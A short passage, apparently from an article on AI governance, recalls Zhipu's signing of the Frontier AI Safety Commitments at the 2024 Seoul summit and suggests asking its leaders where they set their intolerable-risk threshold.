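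At least one of these companies, Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Tang's speech about superintelligence came twenty months later. An interviewer could ask Zhipu's leaders where they have set that level and which of their models has come closest to it.
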